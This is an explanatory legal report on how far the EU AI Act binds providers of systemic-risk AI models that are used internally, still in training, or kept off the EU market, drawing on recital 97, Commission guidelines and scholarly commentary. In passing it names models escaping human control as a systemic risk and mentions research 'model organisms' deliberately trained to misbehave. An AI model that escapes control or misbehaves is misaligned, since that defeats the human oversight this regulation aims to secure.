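# How far the EU AI Act binds providers of systemic-risk AI models that are not on the EU market

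## What does the AI Act require of systemic-risk model providers, and what triggers it?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are applications such as a tool that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The chapter's heaviest duties fall on providers of the most capable of these models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short).

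A company owes those duties because it has supplied a model on the EU market. A company that has built an equally capable model but kept it in-house, or sold it only outside the EU, may owe few or none of them, depending on a handful of definitions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added some prohibitions, but it did not change the definitions relevant here. Their wording is the same in a pre-amendment version of the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page on its official help site for the Act.

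### A product law

The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer's duties apply when it supplies a product on the EU market. A prototype that never leaves the factory is mostly covered by other laws. The Act also adopts much of product law's enforcement and compliance system, including CE marks, harmonised standards and market surveillance authorities.

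The AI Act's stated purpose is also tied to the EU market. Article 1(1) lists the aim "to improve the functioning of the internal market" before health, safety and fundamental rights, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The legal basis for the amending regulation is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of that market.

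The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer to the "Blue Guide", a 2022 Commission notice on product rules in general, for the basic meaning of "placing on the market".

The pattern suits lifts better than AI models. A lift carries no passengers until it is installed, but the company that trained a model can use it internally to write code or run experiments long before any customer sees it.

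### Models and systems

The Act regulates models and systems separately. Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, an example the recital gives and the European Commission repeats in its published answers to common questions. So a chatbot is a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. One company often provides both and has separate duties for each.

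Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose only if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's guidelines use a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that much computation, because it performs one narrow task.

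### The words that trigger the duties

Five definitions in Article 3 do most of the work.

- Article 3(3), provider: whoever develops a model or system, or commissions one, and then under its own name or brand "places it on the market or puts the AI system into service". Building a model is not enough. Payment is irrelevant.
- Article 3(9), placing on the market: "the first making available" of a system or a general-purpose AI model "on the Union market". The event happens once for each model.
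- Article 3(10), making available on the market: supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", provided that it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A free download from a company can count.
- Article 3(11), putting into service: supplying an AI system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union". Models do not appear in this definition at all.
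- Article 3(63), general-purpose AI model: the definition above, minus models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a company that has another company build a model for it and then markets that model is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by someone else is still the provider. The Commission also lists ordinary ways of placing a model on the market: through an interface that lets customers' software call the model (an API), as a download, through a cloud service, by copying it onto a customer's own machines, or inside a chatbot or a phone app.

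Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope for providers, has two triggers for AI systems but only one for general-purpose AI models. It covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". The difference appears deliberate, because Article 1(2) also contains it. Point (a) covers rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, while point (e) covers rules only for placing general-purpose AI models on the market.

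This matters for internal use because "own use", the only phrase in these definitions that plainly describes a company using what it has built, is part of the definition of "putting into service", which applies to AI systems but not to models. If a developer builds its new model into a coding tool for its engineers in Dublin, it may well have put an AI system into service under Article 3(11). Whether it has also placed the model on the market, and so owes the duties in Chapter V, is a separate question. The main text connecting the two is recital 97.

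Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that supply models on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU. A Californian company that opens its API to customers in Germany is therefore a provider under the Act. A Paris company that supplies a model only to customers in Japan has not, on the Act's wording, supplied it on the EU market.

The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market". That seems right as a summary of the Act's articles, but it leaves open what counts as placing a model on the market, which is the question that hard cases depend on.

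### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

A model can qualify as a systemic-risk model under Article 51 in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The second is by a Commission decision, based on criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

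Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the guidelines' rough threshold for a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the same figure in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the figure when technology makes that necessary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

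Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission of the model, but the guidelines allow this only on narrow grounds. The provider may use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It may not argue that safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission considers them part of how the provider manages risks that the model still poses. The Commission also expects the standard for the most advanced models to rise as capabilities improve, so a model that meets it this year may not meet it later.

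Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That impact may come from the model's reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In its general questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, models escaping human control, and the strategic distortion of people's beliefs. Several of these do not obviously depend on the model being sold.

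Article 51 itself contains no market condition. It classifies models, whereas the duties fall on providers, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. A model could therefore pass 10^25 in a data centre and have nobody who is yet, in the strict sense, its provider. (The closing words of Article 3(63) may mean that it is not yet a general-purpose AI model either.)

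### The duties

Articles 53 and 54 apply to providers of all general-purpose AI models, with some relief for open-source ones that systemic-risk models do not get. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the first five of these in their current form:

- Article 53(1)(a): keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request.
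- Article 53(1)(b): give companies that want to build the model into their own systems the information they need about its capabilities and limits.
- Article 53(1)(c): have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Article 53(1)(d): publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.
- Article 53(3): cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities.
- Article 54(1): for a provider outside the EU, appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

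Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- Point (a): evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave.
- Point (b): assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level.
- Point (c): track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, without undue delay.
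- Point (d): protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 52(1) also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet that condition.

Two details of Article 55 are hard to apply to unreleased models. Point (b) covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its supply on the market and its use. A duty to deal with development risks makes most sense if it applies during development, but it falls on a "provider", and a developer becomes a provider only by going to market. Point (c) covers serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system* that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations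 that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition was evidently not written for a model that isn't part of a system.

### When the rules apply

Under Article 113, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, so a company that placed a systemic-risk model on the EU market that autumn had to comply immediately. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when the chapter containing its powers of supervision and investigation took effect, along with Article 101 on fines and most of the rest of the Act. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the same date for the start of enforcement.

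The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points to Article 111(3) for special rules on models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission gives providers of these models until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2025 do not get the extra two years. The transition does not affect a model that has never been placed on the EU market, because both the transition and the duties depend on that placement.

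### Which texts bind

Some of the most important statements about internal use come from the weaker of these sources.

Articles are binding law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, describes recitals as the legislature's reasoning, which authorities and courts use to interpret the enacted text. A recital can therefore determine how an ambiguous article is read, but it cannot override a clear one or create a duty by itself.

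The guidelines rank lower. They set out how the Commission understands the Act, and the Commission acknowledges in them that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees can act on its own reading, but it should expect to defend that reading before the Commission and perhaps later in court. The Commission's web pages and answers to common questions are even less formal.

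Independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on such a code to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code therefore helps providers comply, but it cannot make a company a provider if the Act does not. A signatory may still promise more than the law requires.

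Law firms, scholars and advocacy groups have no authority beyond the quality of their arguments, but those arguments can still matter on questions the articles don't address.

### Five situations

A developer that launches a model publicly in the EU has placed it on the market, so every duty above applies. In five other situations, it is less clear whether those duties apply.

1. The model is still in training or testing. Article 2(8) takes research, testing and development before market placement outside the Act, and the definition in Article 3(63) has a similar exception. But a company may know before training ends that its model will pass 10^25, and the notification duty in Article 52(1) seems to anticipate exactly that.
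2. Only the developer's own staff use the model. Nobody outside the company receives anything, so it is hard to find a "supply" in the ordinary sense of Article 3(10). Recital 97 complicates the answer.
3. The developer uses the model internally to run a product that it sells in the EU. Customers receive the product and never touch the model. In the guidelines the Commission counts some uses of this kind as placing the model on the market.
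4. The developer supplies the model to a few selected customers. Article 3(10) contains no minimum number of customers and no requirement of a public offer, so commercial supply to a single company for use in the EU appears to be enough. A free trial for outside testers is less clear.
5. The developer has released the model elsewhere but withholds it from the EU. It has then made no supply of its own on the EU market, although a customer abroad may build the model into a product and sell that product in Europe, and harm from the model can reach Europe without any sale.

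## Does a model used only inside the company that built it count as placed on the market?

A model used only inside the company that built it probably does not count as placed on the market if nobody in the EU uses it or depends on it. If staff in an EU office use it, or a service sold in the EU runs on it, the answer depends on how much weight one gives to recital 97.

Recital 97 treats some models as placed on the market even though the company never offered them to anyone as models. Under the articles alone, the question would be fairly easy, because a company that keeps a model to itself has not obviously supplied it to anyone.

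Internal use can be riskier than public use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and much more access than customers get, including write access to code and the ability to launch training runs. Employees also tend to get the best models first. According to Matteo Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the research group METR that companies' internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

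Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models used only internally, but leans towards the view that it does. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and first published this detailed legal analysis in December 2025. The revised version of May 2026 is a chapter of the Cambridge Commentary, a scholarly work that aims to give the strongest arguments on each side of unclear provisions (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

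### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

Sentences 9 to 14 of Recital 97 matter here, as numbered in ai-act-law.eu's online copy, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*.

- Sentence 9: the rules for general-purpose AI models also apply when a model is part of an AI system.
- Sentence 10: the duties apply once the provider has placed the model on the market.
- Sentence 11, the integration rule: when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
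- Sentence 12, the internal-process exemption: the model duties "in any case" do not apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and leave people's rights unaffected.
- Sentence 13, the "always" sentence: because of the harm they could do, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
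- Sentence 14, the research exclusion: the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses, before marketing them, solely for research, development and prototyping.

The integration rule is meant to stop a company that sells a chatbot from arguing that it marketed only a system, not a model, and so owed nothing under Chapter V. But the rule also applies when a company puts the system into service, which under Article 3(11) it can do for its "own use". On its face, then, the rule covers some systems that the company never supplies to customers.

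Two details of the wording could support the opposite reading, that the rule covers only models already on the market, but this objection seems weak. The model duties "continue to apply" under the rule, which fits a model that already had them. The rule is also about the "provider" of a model, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. But if the rule covered only models already placed on the market, it would have very little effect, since there is no need to deem those models placed there.

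The internal-process exemption is some of the best evidence that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, because there would be no need to exempt the harmless cases if internal use never counted. However, internal use outside the exemption doesn't automatically trigger the duties. The ordinary rules apply to a company that fails the exemption's conditions, and someone would still have to show that it had placed the model on the market, for example through the integration rule.

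The "always" sentence is harder to interpret, and it matters most for systemic-risk models. It can't literally mean that every such model is subject to the duties, including one that never leaves a server in Texas, because Article 55 puts the duties on providers and Article 2(1)(a) limits which providers the Act covers. "The relevant obligations" might mean only the duties that apply anyway, but then the sentence adds almost nothing.

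The more natural reading lies between these two. The sentence directly follows the internal-process exemption, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text shows, and the reason it gives is the models' potential for serious harm, which is unrelated to selling them. It therefore looks like an exception to the exemption. A company could use an ordinary general-purpose model for inessential internal work without owing any model duties, but it would owe them if it used a systemic-risk model for the same work, having built that model into a system and put it into service in the EU.

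Even on this reading, the research exclusion still applies. A model outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model cannot be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so the word "always" does not extend the obligations to it.

### How the Commission reads it

The Commission has addressed these lines in two places, and the results differ a little.

In its questions and answers on general-purpose AI models, the Commission repeats the integration rule and then limits the exemption to cases that meet all three of its conditions. The company must use the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be a systemic-risk model. This is the middle reading of the "always" sentence. If it is correct, the internal-process exemption does not help the companies with the most capable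 models.

The European Commission's guidelines carry more weight because they are the basis for enforcement. Section 3.1.2 lists nine examples of placing a general-purpose AI model on the market. The first eight are ordinary forms of distribution. The last is a company using a model internally, if that work is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or has an effect on the rights of people in the EU.

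The recital lists conditions under which the duties do not apply, but the guidelines go further and treat a model as placed on the market if either condition fails. That does not follow logically from the recital, and the guidelines give no reason for it. The example also doesn't mention systems, so it appears to apply even if the company has not built the model into one, though in practice it nearly always will have.

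The example does not mention systemic risk either. According to the questions and answers, an internal systemic-risk model is therefore covered even if it does inessential work and affects nobody's rights, but such a model does not match the example in the guidelines. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because the European Commission says its examples give "insights" and requires a case-by-case assessment, and in the following section it restates the integration rule as an additional route, without the exemption. A company could still reasonably complain that the guidelines are less clear than the questions and answers, even though they carry more authority.

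Outside readers have interpreted this material differently. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals. Neither condition depends on systemic risk, so this is sensible general advice that may be wrong for the handful of companies with systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reads the integration rule literally in its explainer on enforcement, where a provider is in scope if it builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service in the EU. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, calls the guidelines' clarifications on "placing on the market" useful but insufficient on their own.

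### Four routes for internal systems

Pistillo starts with AI systems, where the case for coverage is stronger, and finds four routes in Article 2(1).

The **putting into service** route relies on Article 3(11), which includes supply "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define "supply", which Pistillo takes to mean making available. The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on who gives the system input or uses its output. The supply must also be for the system's "intended purpose", which is internal work if the provider built the system for that.

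This is convincing, and Kwon and Casper also read "own use" as an explicit reference to internal deployment. An internal tool may lack some of the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation that Article 3(12) uses to identify the intended purpose, but a company that relied on their absence would have a weak case.

**Placing a system on the market.** This route needs a broad reading of Article 3(10), under which the "use on the Union market" can be the provider's own use. Pistillo bases this reading on two other EU texts. The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in the trader's own business. Read together, these texts would mean that a company places a system on the market when it makes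 the system available to its own staff for business purposes. Pistillo also finds some confirmation in the guidelines' example about internal processes.

However, this reading nearly erases the difference between the Act's two triggers. As Pistillo acknowledges, putting into service would then differ from placing on the market only by also covering non-business uses, and few AI companies have many of those. The wording of the definitions also differs. Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union", while Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market", which suggests that someone other than the provider is involved.

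The borrowed texts are of limited help. The deforestation regulation covers a trader's own use because its definition expressly includes it, which the AI Act's definition does not. The Blue Guide generally treats a product that a manufacturer makes for its own use as not placed on the market, though it notes that some product laws expressly cover own use. The AI Act does so for systems, as "putting into service".

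Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, and the definition does not exclude an organisation that built the system itself. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign AI company whose EU-based staff use a coding agent that the company developed overseas and made available to its workforce worldwide.

Article 2(1)(c) covers some providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. Pistillo applies this provision to research results that a foreign company shares with its European staff.

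None of these four routes leads directly to the duties in Chapter V, because they make the company a provider or deployer of an AI *system*. The heavier duties for systems depend on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and writing code is not in itself one of them. A company could therefore concede all four points and still have no duty to evaluate its internal model for systemic risk.

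### From the system to the model

Applying Chapter V requires showing that the company has placed the *model* on the market. Pistillo offers two ways to do this.

The argument Pistillo finds more persuasive relies on the integration rule. Companies mostly deploy general-purpose models internally. To do useful work, such a model needs tools, permissions, computing power and access to the company's code, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. When the company puts that system into service for its own use, the model counts as placed on the market under recital 97. Hardly any internal model would fall outside this rule, because a model without an interface is not much use.

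The factual steps seem right. The legal step is incomplete because Pistillo quotes the internal-process exemption only in a footnote, although it is the next sentence of the recital and limits the rule. For example, a general-purpose model that summarises a company's meeting notes is part of a system the company has put into service, but the recital exempts it. Pistillo's conclusion that the Act applies to models once a company integrates them into such a system is therefore too broad for ordinary models. The conclusion holds for systemic-risk models, the subject of this report, if the recital's "always" sentence cancels the exemption, but Pistillo does not use that sentence.

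Pistillo's other approach is to apply the broad reading of "placing on the market" directly to models. The objections are the same as for systems, and Pistillo concedes that the reading may fail because it erodes the distinction between the two triggers. The problem is worse for models because the legislature gave systems both triggers but models only one, and the broad reading would in effect add the other.

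That omission is also the main objection to the integration argument. Article 2(1)(a) uses the phrase "putting into service" just before it mentions models, so the drafters could have applied the phrase to models too if they had wanted to cover those that companies use internally.

Pistillo's view of this objection shifted somewhat between versions. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes the first version, lists the omission among the arguments against coverage and says that deploying "an AI model or system" inside a company triggers the Act. The May 2026 chapter limits the claim about deployment to systems. On this more careful reading, which is closer to the Act's articles, a model is covered only if it is part of a system the company has put into service or if the company has placed the model on the market separately.

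There are two replies to the objection. Pistillo suggests, "more speculatively", that the legislature may have left out "put into service" for models because the integration rule made it unnecessary. The other reply is that the drafters did not consistently reserve the phrase for systems. The research exemption in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models" that are "put into service", and Article 2(8) uses similar language. This makes the omission look a little less deliberate, but an exemption cannot widen the Act's scope, and Article 3(11) still defines the term for systems only.

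Pistillo also argues that leaving internal models out would distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to the most capable systems. This assumes that the systems are excluded along with the general-purpose models inside them, but leaving out the models does not require leaving out the systems. If the Act still covers the systems, the anomaly is smaller, because the company would owe system duties for both kinds of system and escape only the additional model duties. That still leaves a gap in the supervision of systemic risk, but courts are less willing to depart from a law's wording to fill a gap than to avoid an absurd result.

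### How much can a recital do?

The integration argument depends on a recital, and recitals have limited legal force. In *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment that Pistillo cites in support, the Court of Justice accepted that a recital can "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule, but said in the same sentence that a recital cannot itself constitute such a rule. In later cases, from *Nilsson* in 1998 to *Secab* in 2026, the Court has refused to let recitals override the provisions they introduce.

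Pistillo applies this case law to a different recital. Recital 109 would exempt people who develop *or* use models for scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) requires that the model be developed *and* put into service for that purpose. Pistillo concludes that the recital cannot loosen the article. A lawyer for an AI company would make a similar argument about the integration rule, that if a recital cannot shrink the Act's scope, it cannot enlarge it either.

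Whether the integration rule enlarges the Act or only explains it seems to depend on how the company uses the model. When a company sells a chatbot, its customers use the model, and the recital only confirms that selling access to the system is a way of supplying the model. When a company uses a model internally to deliver a service, customers benefit from the model without using it directly. Calling this supply "for use on the Union market" strains the phrase's ordinary meaning, but is probably a permissible reading.

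When only the company's engineers use the model, no one outside the company receives it. To cover this case, the recital has to treat putting a model into service as placing it on the market, even though Article 2(1)(a) does not list putting into service for models. That looks more like a new rule than an explanation of the existing one. A court might still accept it, because the Act aims at a high level of protection for health and safety, "making available" is an imprecise phrase, and the recital shows fairly clearly what the legislature intended. But a company that contested the point would have a serious case based on the articles, while the Commission would be relying on the preamble.

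### The exemption for scientific research

Even if internal use counts in general, a company might say that its model only does research. Article 2 still contains research carve-outs after the July 2026 amendment, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an education-law site's copy of the consolidated text, indicates. The relevant one for models in use is Article 2(6), which takes AI systems and models out of the Act altogether if somebody "specifically developed and put into service" the model or system with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". (Article 2(8) deals with work *on* a model before release, as opposed to work done *with* it.)

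The words "specifically" and "sole" make this exemption narrow. A company that trains a general-purpose model to sell, and meanwhile lets its researchers use it, did not develop the model specifically for science. A model that helps both the research team and the legal department has more than one purpose. Recital 25 supports this narrow reading because it keeps any other system that people may use for research subject to the Act, along with "product-oriented" research once the resulting system is on the market or in service.

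The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo distinguishes them using REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research and development means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research includes any scientific development related to product development or the further development of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency gives examples such as scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or improving it in full-scale production.

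Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. AI research would count as scientific if it took place in controlled conditions, at roughly laboratory scale, and did not directly aim at better products or training methods. Examples include work on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and work on reverse-engineering how a network works internally. Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's model of how a fruit fly walks and flies would also qualify. Research on training methods that fix weaknesses in a current product, or on using graphics processors more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

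The purpose test is useful, but Pistillo gives good reasons to doubt the scale test. Science can be done on an enormous scale. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, one experiment's paper announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not mention scale either, and its recital 159 interprets scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded research. The weight limit in REACH works because the legislature specified a number. The AI Act has no number for this purpose, and one tonne of a chemical has no obvious equivalent in computation.

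Purpose is also hard to rely on because the purpose of research often changes later. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that devises and tests a new machine-learning method, which the company later uses as the basis for its next generation of models. The work might count as science when the experiment is run, even though the method is part of the company's product a year later.

### Models that develop their successors

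AI companies increasingly use their models to build better ones. The work ranges from suggesting code to planning and running experiments with little supervision. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, has improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, its chip design and the training of those same Gemini models.

On Pistillo's tests, such work would usually fall outside the Article 2(6) exemption, because its aim is a more capable model or a cheaper training run. This conclusion seems right, and it mostly does not depend on chemicals law. A frontier model that a company uses to develop its successor is usually one that it also sells, plans to sell or uses for other things, so it fails the "specifically developed" or "sole purpose" condition however "scientific" is defined. The borderline cases are models that a company trains purely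 as automated researchers and never uses for anything else. For those, the definition of science would matter, and a lawyer could cite the GDPR to argue for a broad one.

The phrase "AI systems or AI models" may also contain a loophole. Pistillo notes that if a company builds a general-purpose model that it did not develop for science into a system that it did develop for science, the "or" might exempt both, although the Cambridge Commentary's own discussion of Article 2 takes a different view. To use this loophole, a company would build a dedicated research system around its model and let only researchers use that system. Kwon and Casper quote a similar warning from other scholars, that firms could get around the Act "by structuring work as R&D".

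A provider might also rely on the research exclusion in Article 3(63), which does not contain the word "scientific". If this exclusion covers models that a company uses as *tools* for research, then a model used only to help build the next one is not a general-purpose AI model, and the limits in Article 2(6) do not apply.

The definition's research exception more plausibly covers models that are themselves the subject of research, such as prototypes that a team trains, tests and throws away. A broader reading would also exempt models that Article 2(6) is worded to leave out of its own research exemption. Recital 110 also lists models "training other models" among the sources of systemic risk, which would be odd if the Act ignored models that do so inside AI companies.

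The text is still circular. The exclusion lasts until the company places the model on the market, which, under the integration rule, it does by putting an internal system into service. But the integration rule applies only to general-purpose AI models, and the model may not count as one while the exclusion lasts. Pistillo in effect resolves this by letting the exclusion end when internal deployment begins. That fits the rest of the Act reasonably well, but the articles do not prescribe this order, and a company could argue for the opposite order.

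### A coding agent in San Francisco and Dublin

Suppose a Californian company has trained a new model with more than 10^25 operations and built it into a coding agent, but has released neither. The model comes from a separate large pre-training run, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities. The European Commission treats everything a provider later develops from one such run as the same model. So if the agent instead contained a further-trained version of a model the company already sold in the EU, the company would already be that model's provider.

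At first, only engineers in San Francisco use the agent. Then the company gives it to engineers in Dublin too. Finally, the company uses the agent to run an online service that it sells in the EU. The table shows whether the company has placed the *model* on the EU market at each stage, leaving aside the research exemptions.

| Reading | San Francisco only | Dublin as well | Also runs a service sold in the EU |
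|---|---|---|---|
| Articles without recital 97 | No | No, although the company has put a system into service | Probably not |
| Internal-process test, as in the guidelines and Weil's summary | No, unless it affects people's rights in the EU | The same | Yes, if the agent is essential to the service |
| Integration rule with no exemption for systemic-risk models, as in the Commission's questions and answers | No | Yes | Yes |
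| Broad meaning of "placing on the market" | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| "Always" taken literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the model is used only in San Francisco, nearly every reading implies that it has not been placed on the market, because "own use" must be "in the Union". The only exception is the literal reading of "always", which conflicts with Article 2(1)(a). However, Pistillo notes that it is unclear how "in the Union" will be interpreted. If the engineers are in California but the agent runs on servers in Sweden, some of the use arguably takes place in the EU.

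A less obvious complication is that the agent may affect the rights of European customers, even when it runs in California, if it can read a database with their personal data. The guidelines' example depends on where the people are and does not mention where the company runs the process. The guidelines do not specify how much effect is necessary.

**The agent is also used in Dublin.** The readings disagree mainly about this case. The agent is a system in service in the EU, and the company's Irish office is probably a deployer. If the "always" sentence cancels the exemption for internal processes, the model counts as placed on the market and all of Chapter V applies. If it does not, the model remains exempt, because the few dozen engineers in Dublin use the agent only to write inessential code.

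It is strange to make the duties depend on access within the EU, because the model's risks are much the same whether or not the company's Irish staff can use it. The company could avoid the duties by switching off their access. A rule that is so easy to avoid will do little to bring dangerous models under supervision, even if the Commission's reading of it is correct.

The company's legal structure could matter too. Engineers in Dublin often work for an Irish subsidiary, which is a separate legal person from the Californian parent. If the parent provides the agent to the subsidiary, the subsidiary is a recipient, and this is easier to describe as supply in the ordinary sense. A company that employed the same engineers directly through a branch office would have a stronger argument that it had not supplied the agent to anyone.

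The Commission's position is strongest when the company sells a service in the EU, and the engineers' location no longer matters much. Under the guidelines, the company has placed the model on the market if the agent's work is essential to providing that service. Customers never use the model themselves, but they pay for something it helps to produce, so the link to the EU market is real. To reject this reading, a company would have to argue that the Commission had turned an exemption in a recital into a duty.

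Most of the argument would probably be about the word "essential", which neither the recital nor the guidelines define. If the agent monitors the live service overnight and repairs faults without waiting for a human, it is hard to argue that it is not essential. If it drafts code that engineers check and could have written themselves, the company can say that it would provide the same service without the agent, only more slowly. That defence gets weaker as companies give agents more of the work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A company in that position may find it difficult to show that its products, many of which are sold in Europe, do not depend on the models that write them.

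## Do any duties apply while a model is still being trained and tested?

Probably only one duty applies while a new model is in training. The developer has to notify the Commission if it plans to supply the model in the EU and expects the training to pass 10^25 operations. The other duties in Chapter V most likely start when the developer places the model on the market, although several then extend to how it built the model. But if a model is already on sale in the EU, the Commission reads the duties as covering a new version from the start, even if no customer has ever used that version.

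The uncertainty comes from four provisions that are hard to reconcile. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude research and development before a model reaches the market. Article 52(1) nevertheless requires notification of some models still in training, and Article 55(1)(b) mentions risks from "development". The EU's July 2026 amendments changed none of the four.

### Two exclusions for research and development

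Article 2(8), which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows in full, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model from the Act until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. This work must still comply with other EU law, so data protection law applies to personal data in a training set. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 2(8) excludes activities from the Act, while the closing words of Article 3(63) exclude the model itself from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The IAPP relies on both provisions to place pre-market research models outside the Act.

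The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, while the one in Article 3(63) ends only when the company places it on the market. A company that uses its model internally may therefore lose the Article 2(8) exclusion but keep the Article 3(63) one, unless that use counts as placing the model on the market under recital 97.

Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) is hardly an exception, because it covers the time before any internal or external deployment, when the Act would not apply under Article 2(1) anyway. Recital 25 supports this reading, because it excludes product-oriented research only until the result is on the market or in service.

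Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers all stages of development or only some. Development usually starts with experiments and planning, continues with pre-training, and ends with post-training, such as fine-tuning and safety training. The article's wording gives little reason to leave out any of these stages, since it includes the word "any" and pre-training is development in the ordinary sense. The doubt comes mostly from Article 52.

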